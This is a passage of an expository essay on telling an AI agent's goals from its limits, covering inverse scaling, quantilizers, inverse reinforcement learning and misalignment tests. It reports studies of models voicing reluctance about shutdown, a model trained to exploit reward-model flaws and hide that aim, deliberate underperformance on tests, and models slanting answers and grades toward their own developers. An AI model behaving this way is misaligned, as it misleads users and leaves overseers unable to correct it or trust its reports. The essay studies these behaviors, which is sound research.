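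### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning worsens performance, a pattern they call *inverse scaling*. They tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. In one setup, they told the models how much to reason. In the other, they let each model choose, collected five answers to every question and sorted them by length.

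The simplest task was to count two things, such as an apple and an orange, after reading irrelevant mathematics or computer code. The models also solved logic puzzles and predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. They then answered questions from 15 sets about risky behavior, including a set about whether they would accept being shut down. The table shows some of the clearest results.

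| Task | Model | Result with less reasoning | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% correct | 85–90% correct |
| Counting, with five pieces of irrelevant mathematics, model chooses length | DeepSeek R1 | 70% correct | 30% correct |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% correct | about 80% correct |
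| Questions about shutdown | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% accepting | 47% accepting |
| Questions about shutdown | OpenAI o3 | 72% accepting | 76% accepting |

On the counting task, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant material. When a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, some tried to apply the paradox's complicated solution. In the grades task, Claude Opus 4 at first relied mostly on study hours, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely fixed this.

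These results don't all show that longer reasoning causes mistakes. When a model chooses how long to reason, it may write more on problems it was already likely to get wrong. This matters most for the logic puzzles, where longer reasoning was consistently worse when the model chose the length, but results were mixed when the researchers set the budget. The decline in Claude Opus 4's counting is stronger evidence of harm from longer reasoning, because it also appeared when the researchers set the budget.

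The evidence about alignment is more limited. Claude Sonnet 4's answers about shutdown were the only case in which longer reasoning clearly and consistently made a safety-related behavior worse. Most of the other results showed no trend or were noisy. The questions also measured what the model said about shutdown, not whether it would resist, and in its longer answers it often doubted whether its apparent wish to continue was real. Still, someone who tested Claude Sonnet 4 only without reasoning would have overestimated how often it accepts shutdown when it reasons at length. Gema and colleagues recommend testing models across the full range of reasoning lengths. The models they tested all date from 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

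Training can remove some inverse scaling. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that, before training, a model that answers questions about sound did much worse when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of its reasoning and penalized overthinking, the model reached 77.1% accuracy with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

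### An unlimited standard or a range of budgets

One could object that a larger budget doesn't change what a program aims at, only how much of that aim we can see. On this view, the planner that cancels orders was always trying to keep the number of late deliveries low. A definition by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger fits this view. In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020), he calls an agent intent aligned if the best possible policy for its *behavioral objective*, the goal its behavior appears to serve, would be good for people. That policy has no compute limit, so the order-canceling planner fails this test even if it never gets more than ten seconds.

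The definition of intent alignment allows for more mistakes. An assistant that has the right objective but ruins the vaccines for lack of time is still intent aligned. It lacks *capability robustness*, which *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* defines as performing well on one's behavioral objective even in unfamiliar situations. The shop can use this distinction to separate aims from ability, but not to work out which budget is safe.

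The choice of objective can also be unclear. With 20 tours, the footpath planner's behavior fits "find short drives" almost as well as "find drives that the map predicts to be short", but the best policy for the first goal avoids the footpath that the best policy for the second seeks out. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* considers using the objective that the agent's internal search pursues, which would identify the objective for this planner but not for a program that has no internal search.

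Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a stricter test in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, which asks whether a program would cause harm if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If so, he would treat this as a bug, however unlikely the program is to ever have such power. He compares it to rocket software that crashes when four planets align. NASA would fix the software even if the next alignment were a century away, because the crash would reveal a more general fault. He also thinks a design's safety shouldn't depend on an assumed upper limit to an advanced system's power, because it is hard to be confident about that limit.

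This test separates two planners that would both choose the footpath. One aims for a short drive and relies on its map, so it would avoid the footpath if it had all the facts. The other aims for the lowest time on the map and would still choose it. A program can also pass without using unlimited power well, if it stops and asks for approval when it detects that it has gained new abilities.

But the test rejects programs that would be useful and harmless at every budget they will ever have. For these, the shop could state a range, such as "aligned from one second to one minute", and test the assistant throughout it. This would test the program the shop actually runs, which is also what Christiano wanted "aligned" to describe. But an assistant that does well at a few budgets may still fail at one between them, as the tunnel example shows. A faster computer or a new tool could also take the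 assistant outside the range without anyone noticing. A sensible compromise is to build the upper limit into the program, so that it stops when it has more computation than anyone has tested. Yudkowsky also accepts outside limits on a system's power, but only as a backup.

### Limiting optimization on purpose

Another option is to design a program that doesn't search harder when it has more computation. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a design, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the motive with an AI system that is told to win money on the stock market and would do so without regard for whether it accidentally caused a crash.

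A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a set of probabilities for ordinary actions, such as the ones people usually take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their original probabilities. No action then becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. For any harm $c$ that is never negative, including harms nobody thought to measure, it follows that

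$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

Among all policies that keep to the same limit on each action's probability, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility by its own measure.

Suppose the van's assistant draws 10,000 random tours and picks one at random from the best 5% according to its map. About ten of those 500 tours use the footpath, so the chance of proposing a footpath tour is 2%, and the average drive takes 84 minutes. The ordinary planner averages 200 minutes with the same 10,000 tours. If the assistant draws a million tours instead, the chance of proposing a footpath tour stays at 2% because it still picks at random from the best 5%. Best-of-20 sampling also makes each tour at most 20 times as likely as a single random draw would, but that limit rises with every extra tour compared.

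The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary actions carry a small risk of an enormous disaster, making that risk 20 times larger may be unacceptable. The limit also applies to each decision separately, so the risk adds up. Over a year of daily deliveries, the quantilizing assistant would send the van to the footpath about seven times on average, compared with less than once if it chose tours at random. The same limit also applies to good actions, so the probability of choosing a tunnel tour rises from one in a million to at most 20 in a million. The shop could choose a smaller $q$ to find these tours more often, but the bound on harm would weaken in proportion.

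The shop could also undo the limit without changing the program. If it asked the assistant for 50 tours and used the one with the shortest predicted time, the chance of sending the van to the footpath would rise from 2% to about 64%.

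## Inferring goals and limits from behavior

The shop usually can't inspect its assistant's program, so it has to work out both the assistant's goal and how well it can plan from its tours alone. Inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring goals that Kosoy used in her objection to Christiano's definition, deals with this by assuming how an agent's choices depend on its goals.

### Four explanations for one tour

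Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could do without that assumption and infer an agent's goals and limits together. They divide an agent into two parts. A *reward function* $R$ scores each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. A *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, haste and bad habits. A pair of planner and reward function is *compatible* with a policy $\pi$ if

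$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose the van's assistant again proposes a 94-minute tour through its developer's depot, although an 80-minute tour through another depot exists. The developer's depot comes first on the assistant's list. Each pair in the table explains this choice. In the pairs where the fee counts, it is again worth 20 minutes of driving.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for the 94-minute tour | Reward for the 80-minute tour |
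|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-seeking | rational: picks the highest reward | −74 | −80 |
| Fee-seeking, reversed | anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | 74 | 80 |
| Fixed rule | ignores rewards and uses the first depot on the list | any number | any number |
| Loyal but limited | wants a short drive but has time to examine only the first depot | −94 | −80 |

The shop would most like to know whether its assistant is fee-seeking or loyal but limited. The reversed explanation sounds absurd, since it describes an assistant that hates the fee and is so perverse that it earns it anyway. But it fits just as well, and every pair has a reversed twin like this. If we define the planner $-p$ by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, then

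$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

The two minus signs cancel, so the twins behave identically in every situation although they want opposite things.

A planner that ignores rewards is compatible with any reward function. It follows that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, and it means that behavior alone cannot rule out any goal. Using a result by Tom Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever someone does to help the agent, some reward function compatible with the agent's behavior makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

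Observing more mornings of tours would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that have not come up.

Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this problem with two milder ones. Doubling every reward changes neither the agent's choices nor its preferences, so that ambiguity is harmless. Two goals may also recommend the same tours on ordinary mornings but different ones when a road closes. An observer who knows the agent is rational can tell such goals apart by arranging new situations. When the planner is unknown too, even observing the agent in every possible situation isn't enough.

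### Why simpler explanations are no better

Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure complexity as Kosoy does, by the length of the shortest program.

Suppose the shortest program for the assistant's policy takes 1,000 bits. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy and takes only a few extra bits, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. A planner that ignores rewards and outputs this policy, paired with a reward of zero for everything, takes only a few bits more than 1,000, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. Another such pair combines a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate*, and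 the true pair can at best be about as simple as they are. The reversed pair, which negates the true reward function and has the planner undo the negation, is only a few bits longer than the true pair, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for human beings, the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is and which choices count as mistakes. People's judgments about this differ between cultures, and one person's judgments can change with the order in which questions are asked. The conjecture is less convincing for the van's assistant, whose true pair might be a short search program and a simple goal. Even then, the true pair would only tie with a degenerate one on simplicity, because a degenerate planner can ignore its reward and run the same search program.

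Penalizing running time as well as length doesn't break the tie, since the degenerate planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Kosoy's simplicity requirement works only because her measure is also higher when a goal is served well, which excludes anti-rational planners by assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behavior, that no amount of observation can supply. People make them constantly. For example, if a driver turns back for a forgotten parcel, people assume that she made a mistake, not that she wanted a longer drive. People usually agree in such cases, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

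### Learning how an agent goes wrong

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner, which is how an agent turns rewards into moves, from data. Their simulated agents moved around small grids in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, while others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged risks or were too easily tempted by nearby rewards. Each kind also had a version that chose partly at random. The researchers trained a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations to model the planner, then worked backward from moves to rewards.

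They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar grids. That assumption still allows the reversed explanation, so they added one of two others. In one version, the observer already knew the rewards behind 7,000 of the demonstrations. In the other, they assumed the agent was close to optimal, and the network first learned to imitate optimal agents. The table shows how well a perfect planner would do if it pursued the inferred rewards, as a share of the best possible result, averaged over 12 kinds of agent.

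| How the observer treated the planner | Share of the best possible result |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67% |
| Assumed it was optimal apart from random mistakes | 80% |
| Learned it, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learned it, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned it from scratch | 3% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When the agent was optimal, the network that learned from scratch predicted 72% of its moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started from an optimal planner. But the rewards inferred by the network that learned from scratch were nearly worthless. So an observer can predict an agent's moves well and still be completely wrong about the agent's goals.

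Learning the planner also introduced errors. When an exact model of an optimal agent replaced the network, the inferred rewards led to 98% of the best result if the agent was optimal. The exact model also beat the learned planners when the agent was biased but not random, despite not accounting for the bias. But when an otherwise optimal agent chose partly at random, the rewards inferred with the exact model led to only 9% of the best result, compared with about 91% for the learned planners.

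### Goals behind failed plans

Other researchers specify the planner themselves, including its limits. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches until a randomly chosen budget runs out, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then searches again. To infer the agent's goal, the observer simulates this process for every goal on a list and compares the results with what the agent did.

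In one maze, each key opens a single door. An agent used its only key on a door that brought it closer to a blue gem, without realizing that it needed two more keys to reach the gem. The method still inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem. Eight people judged ten such episodes, six of which contained detours or failures, and the method's inferences correlated with their judgments at 0.89. A standard method that treats mistakes as random correlated at only 0.51, partly because it doesn't treat an agent undoing its own steps as unusual.

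Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on five human players, whose way of planning was unknown. Three-quarters of the way through each attempt, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of mazes with three possible goals and 73% of word puzzles with five. The method depends on the assumption that the agent is sincerely pursuing a goal on the observer's list. In the maze, the list contained only three gems, so wanting to fail was not among the possible goals.

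In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) estimate how much computation each agent did. They imagine an agent that walks to an orange star when the path is easy to find, but settles for a blue star when the path to the orange one is just as long and harder to find. The agent's preferences probably didn't change, because the only difference is the difficulty of the search. The common model in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value can't explain the switch, because it doesn't account for how hard an action is to find.

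They first tested their method on simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze. It recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for the model with random mistakes. This was an easy test because the agents planned exactly as the method assumed. In human chess games, the estimated amount of search rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time available, as one would expect. But the share of moves predicted correctly barely improved, from about 43.8% to 44.2%. The chess study also assumed that everyone was playing to win, so it is evidence that an observer can estimate limits when the goal is known, but provides little evidence about inferring both at once.

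An agent's mistakes can make its goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a dangerous hole, with two rewards beyond it. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward it prefers, so an observer can't infer its preference from its choice. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it prefers. The observer can infer this preference only by knowing that the agent is over-optimistic.

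### A slightly wrong model of limits

No model of a real agent's limits will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how much a small error in such a model can distort the inferred goal in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the difference between two goals by comparing how they rank policies, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed rankings.

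Their first finding is that an arbitrarily small error about behavior can produce an error of nearly 1 in the inferred goal. This applies to any model in which behavior varies continuously with rewards. Suppose the assistant chooses between two tours partly at random, but is more likely to pick the one it prefers. If it picks the first tour 51% of the time, it prefers that tour. But an error of two percentage points in the observer's records or model can lower that figure to 49%, and the observer would then infer the opposite preference.

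Being slightly wrong about how much the agent values the future can be just as bad. Suppose an observer assumes that the agent counts a reward one step later at 0.99 of its value. The observer can then add to any inferred goal a gain of 99 points for reaching a depot and a loss of 100 for leaving at the next step. This doesn't affect the fit, because the two cancel under the assumed factor: 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. But if the agent's real factor is 0.98, each visit is worth 99 − 98 = 1 point. If the gain and loss are multiplied by 10,000, the inferred goal is mostly about visiting depots. Skalse and Abate prove that an incorrect factor cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 for any of the standard models. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

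Some errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown that, in the model with random mistakes, misjudging how random the agent is changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. But Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and others in which wrong assumptions about the options an agent was choosing among were sometimes catastrophic. The shop makes this kind of error if it wrongly believes that the assistant had considered the 80-minute tour.

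These theorems are about guarantees over all possible goals, and a sensible observer would reject a goal with million-point gains and losses at every depot. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible goals might help, provided that the true goal stays among them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method probably worked fairly well on players it had modeled incorrectly because there were only three gems to choose from, so a small error had few ways to produce a strange goal. In the shop example, a short list of possible goals would help only if it included the developer's fee.

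### The goals of language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward functions implicit in a model's decisions. Since many reward functions may fit the same decisions, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability for each, tracks how the uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, and checks the inferred rewards by using them to train a model. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the objective a model learned from training on human feedback, then searches the reconstruction for features that reward exploiting flaws in the training. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) models preferences and decision errors together.

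Assigning probabilities to rewards is more honest about uncertainty than reporting only the best fit, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. To calculate these probabilities, the auditor has to specify how likely each behavior would be under each reward, which requires an assumption about the planner. If that assumption is wrong, more evidence may only make the auditor more confident in the wrong goal.

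Good normative assumptions are also harder to find for language models than for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess an animal's motives, such as feeding or fleeing, but it is unclear what drives a language model has, if any. Its beliefs are also hard to determine. When a chat model contradicts itself, it may take no action that shows which statement it believes, so models that act as agents should be easier to study.

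Researchers can check their methods on artificial agents whose goals they know. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does this for simulated agents that take nearly the shortest path to their destinations. It bases its claim of success on comparison with the true goals, and does not claim that behavior alone reveals them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone could use past behavior alone to predict what agents guided by an internal model of the world will do in new environments.

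### Tests that separate the explanations

The shop can start with the four explanations in the first table instead of considering every conceivable planner, and look for a change that would lead them to predict different behavior. Arghal and colleagues note that such experiments can in principle identify a goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent maximizes utility perfectly. The table shows whether the assistant would stay with its developer's depot or switch to another.

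| Change | Fee-seeking, or its reverse | Fixed rule | Loyal but limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets an hour to plan instead of ten seconds | stays | stays | switches |
| The tour through its developer's depot takes 110 minutes | switches | stays | stays |
| Its developer's depot moves to the end of the list | stays | switches | switches |
| An engineer finds the fee in its program and sets it to zero | switches | stays | stays |

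If the assistant switches when given an hour, "loyal but limited" is the only explanation that still fits. If it stays, that explanation becomes less likely, although an hour might still be too short for its search to reach the other depots.

With the stakes raised, the detour adds 30 minutes for a fee worth only 20 minutes to the assistant, so a fee-seeking assistant gives up the fee. Switching routes would rule out the explanations in the other two columns. Continuing to take the detour would be weaker evidence, because the fee might be worth more to the assistant than we assumed.

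Reordering the depots changes which options a hurried assistant examines, so it separates fee-seeking from the two innocent explanations, a fixed rule and a limited search. Moving the fee to another depot without changing the order would test the same thing. Giving the assistant more time to plan can then distinguish between the two innocent explanations.

No test of behavior can exclude every planner that ignores its reward. The table's fixed rule is easy to refute, but a planner that ignores its reward and does everything a fee-seeker would do passes the same tests. The engineer can exclude such a planner by looking inside the assistant and setting the fee in its reward to zero. Changing the reward makes no difference to a planner that ignores it, so if the assistant switches depots, it was not ignoring the fee.

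This requires knowing which part of the program represents the fee. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls rather than folds. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Reading the program in her head would show which explanation is right only if the quantity labeled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance. Features in neural networks have no labels, so researchers have to establish what they mean through experiments like those on the chess and Sokoban networks.

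Even understanding a program perfectly doesn't rule out the reversed explanation of its behavior. Many route planners are written to find the lowest driving time. We can describe such a program as rationally seeking short drives or as anti-rationally seeking long ones, and nothing in the code favors either description. Both predict the same routes, so the difference doesn't matter for prediction. It matters a great deal to a helper that infers a goal in order to serve it, because a helper that acted on the reversed description would look for the longest drives it could find. To rule out that description, we have to assume that agents want what they steer toward, which is part of what "trying" ordinarily means.

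A network that learned to copy a fee-seeking planner may have learned only the planner's behavior, without storing the fee anywhere. In that case, the best evidence is how the developer trained it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Samuel Marks and others that supports this. One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score answers, and also trained it not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, tried to discover it by testing the model's behavior, examining its internals and searching its training data. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

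## When errors count as misalignment

A shop can rarely examine its assistant's training data, so it usually has to judge the assistant by its mistakes. Some mistakes show only that the assistant is limited, while others suggest that it is serving someone else. OpenAI researchers proposed a test to tell the two kinds apart in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a language model trained to write code.

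"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" informally calls a model misaligned if it is "capable" of doing something its user wants but "chooses" not to. A model that lacks the ability is just incompetent. An appendix replaces "chooses" with conditions that an experimenter can check. A model that gives answer B when the user would have preferred answer A is misaligned if it is capable both of giving A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

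The researchers applied this test by giving Codex prompts that contained code with subtle bugs, such as counting one item too many. Codex wrote buggier code after these prompts than after high-quality examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Its work after the good examples showed that it could write better code. The researchers assumed, without testing, that a little extra training would teach Codex to recognize a request for correct code, and concluded that it was misaligned. They thought it was better described as trying to continue the text it was given than as trying to help.

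"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also considers whether unfamiliar prompts, rather than misalignment, led to Codex's errors. The paper judges this unlikely to matter much, because Codex's training code already contained plenty of ordinary bugs.

### What a model is able to do

The test depends heavily on what "capable" means. The appendix counts a model as capable if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, training it on a small amount of extra data or editing its internals, as long as this draws on abilities the model already has. Using these methods to find out what a model can do is called *elicitation*.

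The loyal assistant described earlier searches depots alphabetically and never gets past its developer's depot. When the shop adds "look briefly at every depot first" to its instructions, the assistant finds the 80-minute tour within its ten seconds. So it was capable of finding that tour, and it could tell that the shop wanted a short drive. It therefore counts as misaligned under the Codex test, although its only fault was its habit of searching alphabetically.

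Counting only what the assistant can do with exactly the same instructions, budget and program would avoid this, but then no mistake by a program without randomness would count as misalignment, because the program could only have done what it did. A usable test has to allow some changes to these conditions and forbid others. Reminding the assistant to look at every depot seems fair, but naming the best depot gives away part of the answer, and allowing an hour of planning tests a different budget. The measure of effort relative to capability has the same problem. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests makes the problem worse, because it will seem incapable of things it can do, and its misalignment will look like incompetence under the Codex test.

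### Errors that favor someone else

Another approach is to ask whom the mistakes benefit. On this proposal, a limited agent can make many errors and still be trying to serve its principal, as long as the errors don't systematically favor some other interest. The shop can check this without knowing the best its assistant could have done in ten seconds.

Suppose the shop recalculates its old tours on a fast computer and finds 40 that were much too long. If poor tours were equally likely to use any of the four depots, about 10 of them would use the developer's. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the count typically strays from 10 by chance, is

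$$\sqrt{40 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4}} \approx 2.7$$

Of the 40 poor tours, 25 use the developer's depot, which is 15 more than expected, or about 5.5 standard deviations. A result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about six times in ten million.

That rules out chance, but the depot might also be close to the center of town or first on the assistant's list. The shop can test these explanations by telling the assistant that its developer now owns the southern depot instead of the northern one, then having it plan the same mornings again with the roads, the depots and the order of the list unchanged. The table shows what we would expect if there were again 40 poor tours.

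| | Poor tours through the northern depot | Poor tours through the southern depot |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 25 | 5 |
| After the swap, if the cause is habit or location | 25 | 5 |
| After the swap, if the cause is ownership | 5 | 25 |
| After the swap, if both matter equally | 15 | 15 |

If the detours change with who owns the depots, the shop has good evidence that its assistant's errors depend on its developer's interest. This doesn't prove what goal the assistant has, since any behavior is compatible with any goal given a suitable planner. But an assistant that cares only about short drives would need a strange planner to get worse at finding them wherever its developer owns a depot.

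If the vans still detour to the old depot, the shop learns less. The assistant may have overlooked the notice about the new owner, or it may be sending vans there out of habit, like the network trained to copy a fee-seeking planner.

The direction of errors also can't reveal every kind of misalignment. The assistant that never considers whether its tour will spoil the vaccines benefits nobody by ruining them. Buggy code doesn't benefit anyone either, so Codex wouldn't count as misaligned by this criterion unless we broadened "interest" to include goals such as continuing a text in the same style. Errors that favor someone else's interest are evidence of misalignment, but their absence doesn't show that an agent is trying to help.

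### When a biased estimate is better

The main objection to judging agents by the direction of their errors is that a biased shortcut can be the best a limited agent can do. Suppose using an unfamiliar depot would save 1 minute. The assistant's quick estimate of the saving is right on average but has a variance of 4, so it is typically off by about 2 minutes. Statisticians often judge an estimate by its *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

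The quick estimate has no bias, so its mean squared error is 0 + 4 = 4. If the assistant halves every estimate, the average falls to 0.5 minutes, which is a bias of −0.5. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so the variance falls to 1. The mean squared error is now

$$(-0.5)^2 + 1 = 1.25$$

The halved estimate is wrong on average, but its mean squared error is less than a third of the original estimate's. Halving reduces this error whenever the true saving is less than about 3.5 minutes, but would raise it from 4 to 5 if the true saving were 4 minutes. An assistant that has learned that most savings are small should therefore discount its rough estimates.

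This can produce the pattern that made the shop suspicious. Suppose switching to an unfamiliar depot is worth the driver's trouble only if it saves at least a minute. An assistant that halves its estimates will switch only when its first estimate is at least two minutes, so it will pass up many worthwhile savings and stay with the depot it knows best. That depot may well be the developer's, because the developer supplied years of records about it. Many of the assistant's mistakes would then benefit the developer, even if no better program could run on the same machine.

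Bias alone therefore doesn't prove misalignment. The swap test helps because a cautious assistant has no reason to change its estimates when only the owner changes. It would keep preferring the well-documented depot, while a fee-seeking assistant would switch to the newly owned one.

### Swap tests on language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, using the reputation and interests of the companies that built them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompts and had other language models rate how favorable each answer was. They publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before running the main experiment.

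Finke and Casper's analysis adjusts for the possibility that some companies' scandals may be easier to defend and that some models may be more favorable to every company. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, xAI's models average 0.50 on stories about xAI and 0.45 on other stories, while other companies' models average 0.35 and 0.45. xAI's models are 0.05 more favorable on stories about xAI than on other stories, and the other models are 0.10 less favorable, so xAI's models favor their own company by 0.15.

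The averages in the example are invented, but the real estimate for xAI was also about 0.15. It was 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. At all four companies with an effect, the newest model tested was the least partial. Companies may be reducing the bias, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the shop's swap by changing only the company named in a question. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google. The GPT result seems to conflict with Finke and Casper's result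 for OpenAI, but a model might defend its company against criticism without changing its forecasts.

A company's name is sometimes a legitimate reason to change an answer. Some models took the question about the bubble to be partly about whether the named company was a good investment. Betley and colleagues therefore also showed models a tweet that criticized language models and merely tagged a company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI using language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more optimistic answers when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

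They then asked coding agents to grade a set of written answers. One model had written all of them, but the file attributed them to different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labeled as coming from an old Claude model than to answers labeled as coming from OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's coding agent, which is also called Codex, did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's agent. By the 2021 test, Claude Code looks more clearly misaligned as a result, because the instruction showed that it could grade fairly. (Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results, since they developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first.)

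These experiments can't show where the bias came from. Finke and Casper consider three explanations for their own findings. A company may have wanted its models to protect its reputation. It may have caused the bias by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing, which might describe the company unusually favorably. Or a model may have developed the goal of protecting the company's reputation on its own, because a company's good reputation helps its models survive.

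A user gets the same slanted answer in each case, but the reason for the slant matters for intent alignment. A model that learned too rosy a picture from employees' writing may sincerely believe what it tells the user, so it could still be trying to help. Bias that favors someone's interests is therefore stronger evidence about whom a system benefits than about what it is trying to do.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

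Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined how consistent models' errors are. They reasoned that a model pursuing the wrong goal would keep making the same kind of mistake, while a confused one would make different mistakes each time. To measure this, they divided error into the square of the bias and the variance, as in the example of the halved estimate. Here, variance measures how much a single model's answers to the same question differ between attempts. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

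$$\frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

where $q_i$ is one of the questions. Suppose a drive takes 80 minutes. An assistant that always estimates 90 minutes has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so it scores 0. An assistant that says 70 half the time and 90 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100, so it scores 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers per question. They also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function.

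The longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors became. Models reason longer about hard questions, so to control for difficulty, the researchers also compared different attempts at the same science question or software repair. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also made errors more consistent, because it reduces variance without affecting bias.

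The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues call the result about long tasks their most robust finding and the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent".

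They take the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. However, they believe the training goals in their tasks were close to the intended ones. If developers reward the wrong thing, better models may pursue it more reliably, and bias could then account for most of the error. An assistant trained to earn depot fees would send vans to its developer more consistently as it improved.

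### Whether consistency indicates a goal

RobertM (2026) soon criticized the paper in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that consistent errors caused by a lack of ability are different from those caused by a wrong goal. For example, a small network that always stops short of the lowest point isn't trying to reach some other point. He also objected to the word "incoherence", which the paper originally used. By the paper's definition, a rock is perfectly coherent, and a model that is almost never wrong can score close to 1 for incoherence if its few errors vary.

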